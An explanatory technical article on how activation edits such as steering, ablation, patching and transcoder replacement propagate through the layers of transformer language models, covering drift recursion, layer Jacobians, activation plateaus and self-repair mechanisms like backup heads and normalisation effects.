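# How activation edits at many layers of a language model accumulate and interact

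## What it means to edit activations at several layers

Activation editing changes the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, but leaves its learned weights alone. Some researchers use it to find out which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour, by removing or swapping a part and seeing how the output changes. Others use it to change the behaviour, for instance to make a model write less toxic text. Many of these methods now edit several layers in one run, or all of them, which makes the result harder to predict. Each layer works on what the earlier layers have passed on, so an early edit changes the activations that every later edit acts on.

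### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. The software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call a feed-forward network. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it. Heads are the only components that move information between token positions. The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

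Each attention block and MLP block adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total across layers is called the residual stream, and it holds one vector per token. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure to write the logits as a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. This sum correctly divides up a run that has already happened, but most terms depend on earlier ones, so changing one term can also change others.

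Modern transformers also normalise the vector before each block uses it. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

LN(z) = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

Some models, including Llama 2, use a variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Only the block's input is normalised, so the stream itself keeps its length. If an edit makes the stream vector much longer, σ grows, and everything else in the vector shrinks in the next block's input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave normalisation out of their equations in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* for simplicity, and note that interpretability work often does so. That is reasonable for one small edit, which barely changes σ, but less safe for several large ones.

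### The forward pass with edits

Let u(l) be the residual stream that enters layer l in an ordinary run, and let F_l stand for everything that layer l adds to it, normalisation, attention and MLP included. Then

u(l+1) = u(l) + F_l(u(l))

Now suppose that a researcher adds a vector d(l) to the stream after layer l, with d(l) = 0 wherever there is no edit. Calling the edited state x(l), the run becomes

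x(l+1) = x(l) + F_l(x(l)) + d(l)

The drift at layer l is the edited state minus the unedited state on the same input, D(l) = x(l) − u(l). Subtracting the first recursion from the second gives

D(l+1) = D(l) + [F_l(u(l) + D(l)) − F_l(u(l))] + d(l)

Both runs start from the same embeddings, so the drift starts at zero. If the only edit is at layer 3, the two runs are identical up to that point, and layer 4 is the first to receive a different input, u(4) + d(3) instead of u(4). It therefore adds F_4(u(4) + d(3)), which in general differs from the F_4(u(4)) it would have added. Layer 5 receives the edit plus that difference, and every later layer also receives a changed input unless the changes cancel exactly. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) measures this kind of difference directly by comparing what a later layer contributes in a normal run with what it contributes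 after an intervention on an earlier layer.

Drift also spreads to later tokens. Attention heads carry information forward through the text, so an edit to one token's vector can reach the vectors of all the tokens after it. When an edited model generates text, that text becomes part of its next input. The two runs then soon differ in their input as well as their processing, so measuring drift in the sense above requires feeding both the same text.

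### Four kinds of edit

The recursion covers every edit in this literature, so long as d(l) stands for the difference between what enters the stream and what would otherwise have entered it. (An edit to an attention head also changes the input of the MLP in the same layer. Treating the two blocks as separate steps takes care of this, and the form of the recursion stays the same.)

In the simplest case, steering, the researcher picks a direction v(l), the steering vector, and adds d(l) = αv(l), where α sets the strength. A common way to find the vector, which Zhang and colleagues describe, is to average the activations on prompts that elicit a behaviour, average those on prompts that elicit its opposite, and subtract one average from the other. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, the remaining layers then process the shifted state and produce the next-token distribution,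 and repeating the edit at successive positions can influence a whole response. When several layers are steered, the total dose depends on the strength at each layer and the number of steered layers.

Directional ablation is closely related to steering, but it removes a direction from the stream instead of adding one. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives its formula as x − r rᵀx, where r is a unit vector. In the terms used here, d(l) is −r rᵀ times the state at the point of the edit. The size of the edit therefore depends on how much of r the stream contains at that point, which in turn depends on any earlier edits.

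Ablation means removing a component's contribution, usually to test whether a behaviour needs that component. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They use mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resampled ablation instead uses the component's output on a single other input. The choice of method matters because zeroing can push the model off-distribution, producing activations unlike those it produces on ordinary inputs. Ferrando and colleagues warn that this can undermine conclusions about what the component does.

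Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another, carefully chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one MLP's output, for example, with the saved value, and check how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. The test detects only the effects of activations that differ between the prompts, so it isolates the landmark and leaves out shared features such as the sentence being in English. Inserting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run is called noising, or resampled ablation, and shows which activations the behaviour needs. Denoising inserts clean activations into a corrupted run to show which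 are enough to restore the behaviour.

The last kind of edit replaces a component with an approximation of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a transcoder as a sparse model that imitates an MLP's mapping from input to output. Sparse means that only a few of its internal units are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. Researchers can replace all the MLPs at once with transcoders. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls the result a replacement model and uses it to trace the steps by which a model arrives at an answer. This replacement model uses cross-layer transcoders, whose units can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and of every later one (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Here d(l) is the approximation error, so all the drift in a replacement model is unwanted, whereas steering is meant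 to cause some drift.

### A test case and three measures

Much of the work on ablation and patching uses one small task, which Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. They gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct completion is "Mary". A short procedure gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of components that together perform the task, made up of 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes backup heads that take over when the Name Movers are ablated. This is an example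 of self-repair, in which later components partly offset an ablation.

The natural measure for this task is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on it. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most for patching, partly because it ignores anything that raises both names' logits equally and partly because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. The second reason is especially important when testing whether effects add up. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so two edits whose effects on the logits add exactly can seem to interact when measured in probabilities. However, a patch that simply damages the model can raise the logit difference by lowering the logit of the wrong answer.

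For replacement models a researcher usually wants to know whether anything at all has changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full next-token distribution P of the original model with the distribution Q of the edited one:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

This measure is zero only if the two distributions agree. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses it, along with how often the two models agree on the most likely token, to judge a replacement model as a whole. The paper separately measures how closely each transcoder matches its own MLP, and finds that the whole-model and per-transcoder results can diverge.

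Steering a model too strongly can turn its output into nonsense, so the text itself needs to be checked. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text. Jumbled words score higher than ordinary prose. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering many layers at once, plots perplexity beside the change in behaviour as the steering strength increases. A low score doesn't guarantee good text, because a model that keeps repeating one phrase can also score low.

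### What the drift contains

In the recursion for D(l+1), the drift that leaves layer l has three parts. The edit d(l) is the change the researcher intended to make at that layer. D(l) is the propagated shift from edits at earlier layers. The bracketed term is the model's reaction, which is the change in the layer's own contribution caused by its changed input. At the next layer, d(l) is part of the propagated shift, and layer l+1 reacts to d(l) and the earlier shift together.

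*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a steering vector as another addition to the running sum, which later layers process as they would any natural activation. This describes the arithmetic correctly but leaves open what effect the edits will have, and people who steer several layers expect different things. *CircuitSteer* justifies editing successive layers by arguing that the stream would otherwise recover towards its unsteered path between edits, and so treats this recovery as something to overcome. Nguyen and colleagues emphasize that the edits depend on each other, and argue that a researcher has to take an intervention at one layer into account before making the next.

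A toy model shows how strongly the final drift depends on the reaction. Suppose the stream is a single number, each of ten layers adds a times its input, and we add an edit of 1 at each layer. If a = 0, there is no reaction and the final drift is 10. If a = −0.5, each layer removes half of the drift it receives, and the final drift is just under 2. If a = 0.5, it is about 113. In all three cases the joint drift equals the sum of the drifts that the ten edits would cause separately, because these layers are linear. So whether drift fades or grows does not determine whether separate effects predict the joint effect. Real layers are nonlinear because they contain the softmax in attention, the nonlinear function in the MLP, and the division in LayerNorm. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that patches at different points in a model compound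 through shared nonlinearities in a way that individual patches do not. For real models, the question is when the intended change, the propagated shift and the reaction add up, cancel, or grow out of control, and how far the answer depends on the size and number of the edits.

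## How a single edit changes what later layers receive

Suppose a researcher adds a vector d to the residual stream after layer k and changes nothing else. The drift that enters layer k+1 is then exactly d. How the drift changes after that depends only on the later layers' reactions, which are given by the bracketed term in the recursion for D(l+1).

### The small-edit approximation

For a small drift, the reaction is close to linear. Let A(l) be the Jacobian of F_l at the unedited state u(l). This is the matrix of partial derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th output per unit of change in the j-th input. Then

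F_l(u(l) + D(l)) − F_l(u(l)) ≈ A(l) D(l)

and the error shrinks roughly with the square of the drift's length. Adding the drift that the stream carries past the layer unchanged gives D(l+1) ≈ (I + A(l)) D(l), where I is the identity matrix. Write J(l) for I + A(l), the Jacobian of the whole layer. Repeating the step from layer k+1 up to layer L−1 gives

D(L) ≈ J(L−1) J(L−2) ··· J(k+1) d

If this holds, doubling d doubles the shift at layer L. The product also depends on the prompt, because each Jacobian is evaluated at a particular state u(l), so the same steering vector can produce different shifts on different inputs. For a text of several tokens, d and D stack the vectors for all the tokens, and the Jacobians include the attention terms that carry a shift from one token to later ones. Worst-case bounds on drift and several control methods start from the same product.

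In the ten-layer toy model, J(l) was the single number 1 + a, so every edit grew or shrank at the same rate. When J(l) is a matrix, two edits of equal length can grow or shrink at very different rates. For example, a layer might turn the drift (x, y) into (0.5x + 4y, 0.5y). It would then turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 0), which is half as long, and (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long and points 83 degrees away from its old direction. Mathematicians call such a matrix non-normal. Both drifts would fade to nothing after enough such layers, but an edit made a few layers before the output passes through too few of them for that to happen.

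### What makes a shift grow, shrink or turn

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) derived the Jacobian of each part of a transformer layer and measured it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They repeated the analysis on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and got qualitatively the same results.

The MLP mostly stretches shifts. Its largest stretch factor is above 1 in every layer, and the average squared stretch factor for a randomly oriented shift is above 1 in all but the first few layers. Both increase towards the output, where more of the MLP's internal units are active.

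A shift affects attention in two ways. If the attention weights are held fixed, each token receives a weighted average of the shifted vectors, and averaging cannot lengthen the shift beyond what the head's own matrices do. But the shift also changes the weights, and therefore the proportions in which the head mixes tokens. This second effect is nonlinear. It would vanish only if each head put all its weight on a single token, and the heads in this model spread their attention more widely than that.

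Normalisation works against both. For the root-mean-square variant, leaving out the learned scale, the Jacobian is

(1/s)(I − x xᵀ/‖x‖²)

where x is the stream vector and s is the root mean square of its entries. The bracket deletes whatever part of the shift points along x, and the factor 1/s shrinks the rest. A shift that merely lengthens the state therefore never reaches the next block. Depth matters too. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that the stream's entries grow from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, so a vector of fixed length changes the input of a late block less than that of an early one.

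The skip connection, the path by which the stream bypasses each block, carries the whole shift forward, including the part that normalisation deletes from the block's input. After a layer, the squared length of the drift is

‖D‖² + ‖A D‖² + 2 Dᵀ A D

The first two terms cannot be negative, so the drift shrinks only if the layer's reaction A D points against D strongly enough for the last term to outweigh the second. A reaction at right angles to the drift both turns and lengthens it.

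Whether a layer preserves or changes the direction of a shift depends on its depth. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed full layer Jacobians for three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, on 1,000 text samples. For each layer, they compared the input directions that the layer stretches most with the corresponding output directions. The overlap is 1 if the two coincide and about 0.016 by chance. In Llama it rises from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, so early layers change a shift's direction and late layers largely preserve it. Late layers do so because their own responses to the shift are smaller relative to what the skip connection carries. Those responses are no better aligned with the shift than in early layers, since the overlap without the skip connection stays below about 0.20 at every depth.

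### The size of the shift

Jacobians describe infinitesimal changes, so Jaca and colleagues also studied perturbations of finite size. They perturbed one token's embedding in several directions and measured the length of the resulting drift at each layer. The drift grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. They interpreted the late decrease as the model's computation converging on a next token. In the middle layers, where the drift was level, its length followed a power of the initial length, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. An exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality, as the Jacobian product predicts. The power law did not hold for the smallest perturbations, because rounding in 16-bit arithmetic sets a minimum size for the drift.

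In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) scaled down one token's embedding by a chosen percentage and measured how far the vectors of later tokens moved. For changes below about 10%, the movement was proportional to the percentage at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and in the last layers of Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL. After the first layer, the shift was nearly perpendicular to the unedited vector, so it changed the vector's direction but barely changed its length. The prompts were repeated strings of random tokens, so the experiment doesn't establish how wide the linear range is on ordinary text.

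How much an edit grows depends heavily on its direction. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 Llama layers and computed the effective rank of the product, a count of the directions that carry most of the total stretch. It was 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. Training creates most of this concentration. In OLMo, the effective rank is about 326 before training and about 42 after it. Effective rank is a relative measure, so it would be just as low if every direction grew and seven of them grew far more than the rest. The paper's conclusion that only about seven input directions "survive" from end to end is therefore too strong. The result does imply that two steering vectors of equal length at an early layer can have enormously different effects at the last one. A researcher can't predict this difference from a single layer, because the directions that one layer stretches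 most overlap with the most sensitive directions of the next at or near chance level.

### The direction of the shift

If a shift kept its direction through later layers, steering at layer 5 would amount to steering at layer 15 with a rescaled vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea by using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one steering vector at a time, each at a different layer, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It. Vectors at many different layers improved accuracy by similar amounts. An early vector might therefore work because the layers in between turn it into the vector that training finds at a later layer.

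When a trained steering vector was added at one layer of the Qwen model, the resulting shift at the next layer was almost the same for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Over further layers the shifts for different tokens became less alike, though the similarity stayed above 0.3, and they became more alike again near the output. Within a few layers the shifts were also nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors trained at those layers. Perpendicular vectors can sometimes produce the same behaviour, so a further experiment trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither matched the original's accuracy, so steering at different depths seems to work through different mechanisms.

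The differences between the effects of steering at different layers mostly disappear by the final layer. For any two layers before the last, the average shifts that steering caused at the final layer had a similarity of at least 0.75. The shift from the last-layer vector, which no further layer processes, had a similarity of about 0.21 to the others. Some convergence is expected because the vectors were trained for the same purpose.

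Sinii and colleagues also tested how much a single layer's processing can contribute to a vector's effect. They took the vector trained for Qwen's penultimate layer and added it after the final layer instead, so that no layer processed it. It then did only about as well as the weaker vector trained for the last layer. When the final MLP processed the vector but the final attention block did not, over half of the gain remained.

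The way later layers turn an edit can be quite regular. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to report when someone had injected a concept vector v at layer 28 of 42, and to name the concept. They then fitted an affine map, Av + b with one fixed matrix A and one fixed vector b, on 140 concepts to predict the resulting shift at layer 41. For 28 new concepts, the predicted shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual ones, compared with 0.44 for rescaling v. Adding the predicted shift directly at layer 41 gave almost the same detection probability as the ordinary steered run (0.503 against 0.502), while adding v itself there gave 0.326, about the same as random noise.

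This is good evidence that the shift turns, but it is weaker evidence for a linear rule than the gap between 0.85 and 0.44 would imply. The shifts for different concepts gradually rotated towards a common direction, and by layer 41 their similarity to it was about 0.75. A map that ignored v and always predicted that direction would therefore also score about 0.75, so the matrix A accounts only for the improvement from there to 0.85. The map also adds a constant b, which the Jacobian product cannot include because it must give a shift of zero for an edit of zero. The map is better understood as a summary of what happens to vectors of roughly the size used in the experiment. Fine-tuning did not create the regularity, since a similar map for the original model reached 0.79, against 0.83 for the fine-tuned one in the same comparison.

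### Experiments in which the state returns

Several teams have found that after an edit, later layers can move the activations back toward their usual values. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes rotating the activations within a narrow subspace by more than 90 degrees at one layer. In models without mixture-of-experts layers, the angle was back to within about a degree of normal by the penultimate layer. To change the generated text lastingly, the experimenters had to apply the rotation at about 70% of the network's depth, where fewer layers remain to undo it, and repeat it for every new token.

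The size of an edit affects how much of it later layers undo. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The experimenters steered layer 6 to change the model's internal estimate of how far the refinement had got, then read that estimate at later layers with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations. For most target values, the estimate was almost back to normal in the final blocks, but part of the error remained after steering towards extreme values.

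The depth of an edit also affects what later layers receive. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts replaced Llama's state with points from a grid and traced what followed. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to move back towards the normal path. Those displaced at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those displaced at layer 31, the last, ended further still. The experiment used one prompt and followed the paths in a two-dimensional projection, so we can't tell whether the state recovered in the other 4,094 dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts doubt that such large jumps are a good guide to subtler edits.

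Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected ordinary steering vectors into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After the injection, the cosine similarity between the edited and unedited states climbed back towards 1, and the component of their difference along the injected vector decayed exponentially. The researchers conclude that the network actively weakens perturbations, but both results could also occur without any weakening. The component along the injected vector also falls when the difference changes direction without shrinking, and the cosine similarity also rises when the residual stream grows while the difference stays the same length.

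Another result from the same experiments suggests that much of the edit's influence had moved to other tokens. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at layer 2 into the tokens of one of five sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They read the model's developing answer by applying the output matrix to the last prompt token's activations at intermediate layers. Accuracy was 28% at layer 4, close to the 20% expected by chance, but reached 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. While the shift at the edited tokens was fading, attention was carrying its effects to the last token, which had not been edited. Measuring drift only at the edited tokens would therefore have made the model seem to be recovering from the edit.

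### Stable regions and activation plateaus

On a more specific account of damping, small changes to the state have little effect until they pass some threshold, after which the effect rises sharply. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", and recorded the last token's state after the first layer, giving states A and B. They replaced A with A + α(B − A), raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps and measured how far the final state moved. For dissimilar prompts, it hardly moved at either end of the range but jumped somewhere in the middle. They call the flat stretches stable regions, and other work calls them activation plateaus.

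Untrained models respond almost linearly along the whole path. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with training and with model size, for models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For pairs of similar prompts, such as ones ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the response was nearly linear. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that the two prompts' states lie in the same region. They found the pattern in several model families but not in Gemma.

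Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models, and asked whether the width of a plateau depends on the direction of the edit. They rotated the state at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the drift at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which that drift exceeds a set threshold.

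Their motive was a theory about how models store information. Models seem to represent more features, such as gender or sentiment, than the stream has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap and each active feature slightly activates others. A network that computes with such features needs to suppress this interference but still respond to real features. It should then tolerate a mixture of two feature directions better than either direction alone. To test this, they rotated the state by an angle α towards mixtures of two directions, with a mixing angle φ, and fitted the exponent p in

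(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions. If p = 2, mixtures get no special treatment. Directions built from contrasting prompts, the usual recipe for steering vectors, gave a median of 2.30, and random directions gave 2.02. As the researchers rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

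The difference is consistent but small. Under the formula with p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions with equal plateau-breaking angles has to go only about 5% further, measured by sin α, than either direction alone to break the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect imperfect estimates of the true feature directions to lower p, and in a toy network with known features they measured values of 3 to 3.4. They also allow for other explanations of plateaus, such as general robustness acquired in training or a tendency to return unusual states to the region that ordinary inputs occupy.

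The exponent p can also indicate when the small-edit approximation fails. If M is the Jacobian product, a linear response to an edit v has squared length vᵀMᵀMv, which is quadratic in v, so p = 2. A value reliably above 2 suggests that edits big enough to break a plateau are too big for the linear approximation, at least along the directions that people steer with. A value of 2 doesn't show that the response is linear, because many nonlinear responses also give p = 2.

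Plateaus can be compatible with the proportional responses in the earlier experiments. Inside a plateau, the drift may well be proportional to the edit, with a small constant. The Jacobian at the unedited state describes the response inside the plateau, so it will underestimate the effect of an edit that moves the state out of it. Edits used for practical steering are often that large. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim produced text about poverty or about women by rotating the state by 20 to 30 degrees, which displaces it by 35% to 52% of its length. Luick's proportional range ended at about 10%, though for other models and a different kind of edit.

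### How long an edit has to stay in place

An edit could have a lasting effect in two ways. Later layers might keep responding to the added vector for as long as it remains in the residual stream, or they might soon convert it into another change that persists without it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguished between these by adding a vector d at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. If D is the total change that reaches the later layer, the subtraction leaves D − d, the accumulated reactions of the layers in between.

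One study tested seven function vectors in each of two models. A function vector is the average output of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. Each test prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, so that it no longer demonstrated the task, and the test was whether adding the vector restored the right answer. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector again removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came from blocks 22–24 of 28 onwards in Qwen2.5-7B, and from blocks 18–25 of 32 onwards in Llama-3.1-8B.

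So the layers do not quickly turn the vector into a change that sustains itself. However, the test has a weakness, because subtracting d cancels the original edit only if the stream still holds d at full strength. If intermediate layers have weakened the shift or changed its direction, the subtraction is partly a new edit in the opposite direction, which could also remove the effect.

Shih and colleagues also compared one successful steering vector in each model with the natural change, which they measured for each prompt as the difference between the model's state on shuffled examples and its state on correct ones. The steering vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. For comparison, the team replaced the last token's state with its correct-prompt value at the chosen layer and every later one, which produced the right answer on all 64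 test prompts. Steering achieved 54% of the improvement from this replacement in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Vectors shortened to the natural length achieved 0.7% and 1.7%, respectively.

An effect proportional to the edit's length explains these results about as well as a plateau in which only large edits have much effect. Proportionality predicts that the smaller edit has an effect of 0.7% in Qwen (54% divided by 77), which matches the measured value. For Llama it predicts 3.2% (82% divided by 26), which lies within the 95% interval of −0.2% to 3.5%. Measurements at only two lengths cannot show how the effect changes between them.

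Inserting the correct-prompt state at the chosen layer alone also failed, achieving 1.4% of the improvement in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama. This failure is more surprising because the model reaches that state when it does the task properly. The edit changed only the last token, so later attention heads could read the shuffled examples again from the earlier tokens. This may be why the replacement worked only when the team repeated it at every layer.

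A small edit can have a lasting effect when later steps use the information it changes. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a position in a puzzle and write it down after every move. One part of the position was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. Flipping that bit within a 16-dimensional subspace at layer 12 made the model apply the next move to the altered position in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. Edits to random subspaces of the same size did so about 2% of the time. In the second version, when the model continued writing on its own, its answers followed the altered position about 86% of the time at each of the next three moves. By then the model had written the altered position down, so the change no longer depended on the original edit.

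## How later layers compensate for an ablation

Deleting a component often does less harm than its contribution to the output would suggest, an effect called self-repair. Some of this effect is only arithmetic, and some may come from components that respond to the deleted component in every run, including those where it is intact.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case was the backup heads of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Movers, the backup heads compensated, and another group of later heads, the Negative Name Movers, lowered the correct name's logit less than before. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup came from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero and could teach a model to tolerate missing parts.

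McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and applied resampled ablation to one attention or MLP block at a time. In one example, ablating layer 18's attention block made layer 20's attention block contribute substantially more to the logit of the model's preferred answer, while the contributions of other attention blocks hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

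Many late MLPs also responded to the ablation. In the normal run they lowered the logit of the most likely token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Later attention blocks accounted for more of the response than the MLPs after early ablations, but after an ablation at layer 23 almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

### Direct and total effects

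To measure compensation, researchers compare two effects of the same ablation. Let w be the row of the output matrix for the correct token, with the linear parts of the final normalisation folded in, and let S be the number by which that normalisation divides the stream. A component that adds the vector c to the stream then contributes w·c/S to the token's logit. If an ablation replaces c with c′, its direct effect is

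ΔDE = w·(c′ − c)/S

This formula keeps S and the output of every other component at their normal values. The total effect, Δlogit, is the change in the logit when everything after the ablation is free to react. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the gap between them as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In terms of drift, the direct effect comes from the ablation's own change to the stream, and self-repair comes from the later layers' reactions and any change in S.

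The gap can also be negative, when ablating a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head contributed because later components that relied on it do worse. In Chinchilla, this was normal only for early layers, which contribute almost nothing to the logits directly but cause large losses when ablated. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. When a middle layer was ablated, later attention blocks and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating an attention block that adds 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

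Compensation in Chinchilla was also fairly regular. At layer 23, a straight-line fit between an ablated block's direct effect and the compensation for it accounted for 92% of the variance. Rushing and Nanda found much less regularity when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and repeated the experiment on several other models. For many heads in the later layers, subsequent components made up for part of the lost effect on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes they restored almost none of the effect, and sometimes they restored more than was lost, so that the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect on a token did not predict how much ablating the head would change the logit.

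### Repair by the final normalisation

Some of the heads with self-repair were in Pythia's last layer, even though no later component receives their output, because the attention and MLP blocks in each Pythia layer read the same input. Only the final normalisation acts on the output of these heads before the logits are computed.

Suppose the stream at that point consists of two perpendicular parts, one of length 3 from the head and one of length 4 from everything else. The whole stream has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. If normalisation divides by the length, the second part enters the output matrix with length 4/5. Now ablate the head. The stream is only 4 long, and the second part enters with length 4/4 = 1. Its normalised length has risen by a quarter, although no other component has changed its output. (Real normalisation divides by a fixed multiple of the length, which gives the same ratio.)

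To see what this does to a logit, suppose that the correct token's logit is simply the sum of the two normalised lengths. It starts at 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The direct effect of the ablation is −0.6, which predicts a logit of 0.8, but the actual logit is 1. Normalisation has repaired 0.2, a third of the loss. For a last-layer head in a model like Pythia, the general formula is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

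where S′ is the divisor after the ablation. In the example, S/S′ is 1.25, and the formula gives 0.25 × 1.4 − 1.25 × 0.6 = −0.4, as it should. If the logit depended more than three times as strongly on the second part as on the first, the same ablation would raise it. Rushing and Nanda observed this with a last-layer head in the smaller Pythia-160M, where setting the head's output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping.

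The repair depends on the ablation shortening the stream, which it usually does because a head with a large direct effect tends to write in a similar direction to the other components that predict the same token. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resampled ablation, 99% under mean ablation, and 100% under zero ablation. Even a 2% decrease in the divisor can matter, because it widens a gap of 10 between two tokens' logits by 0.2, and a direct effect of 1 is already large for a single head.

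Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Their introduction describes this figure as a share of the self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect, on the 2% of tokens where each head matters most. They also capped each token's value between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped ratios were too extreme to average. Capping turns every negative value into zero, so random variation alone can push the average up. The figure is good evidence that normalisation contributes to self-repair but a poor estimate of how much, and Rushing and Nanda advise treating it as a rough indication.

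### Neurons that erase less

Erasure can produce self-repair even when no other component takes over the ablated one's function. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes the 1 but also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

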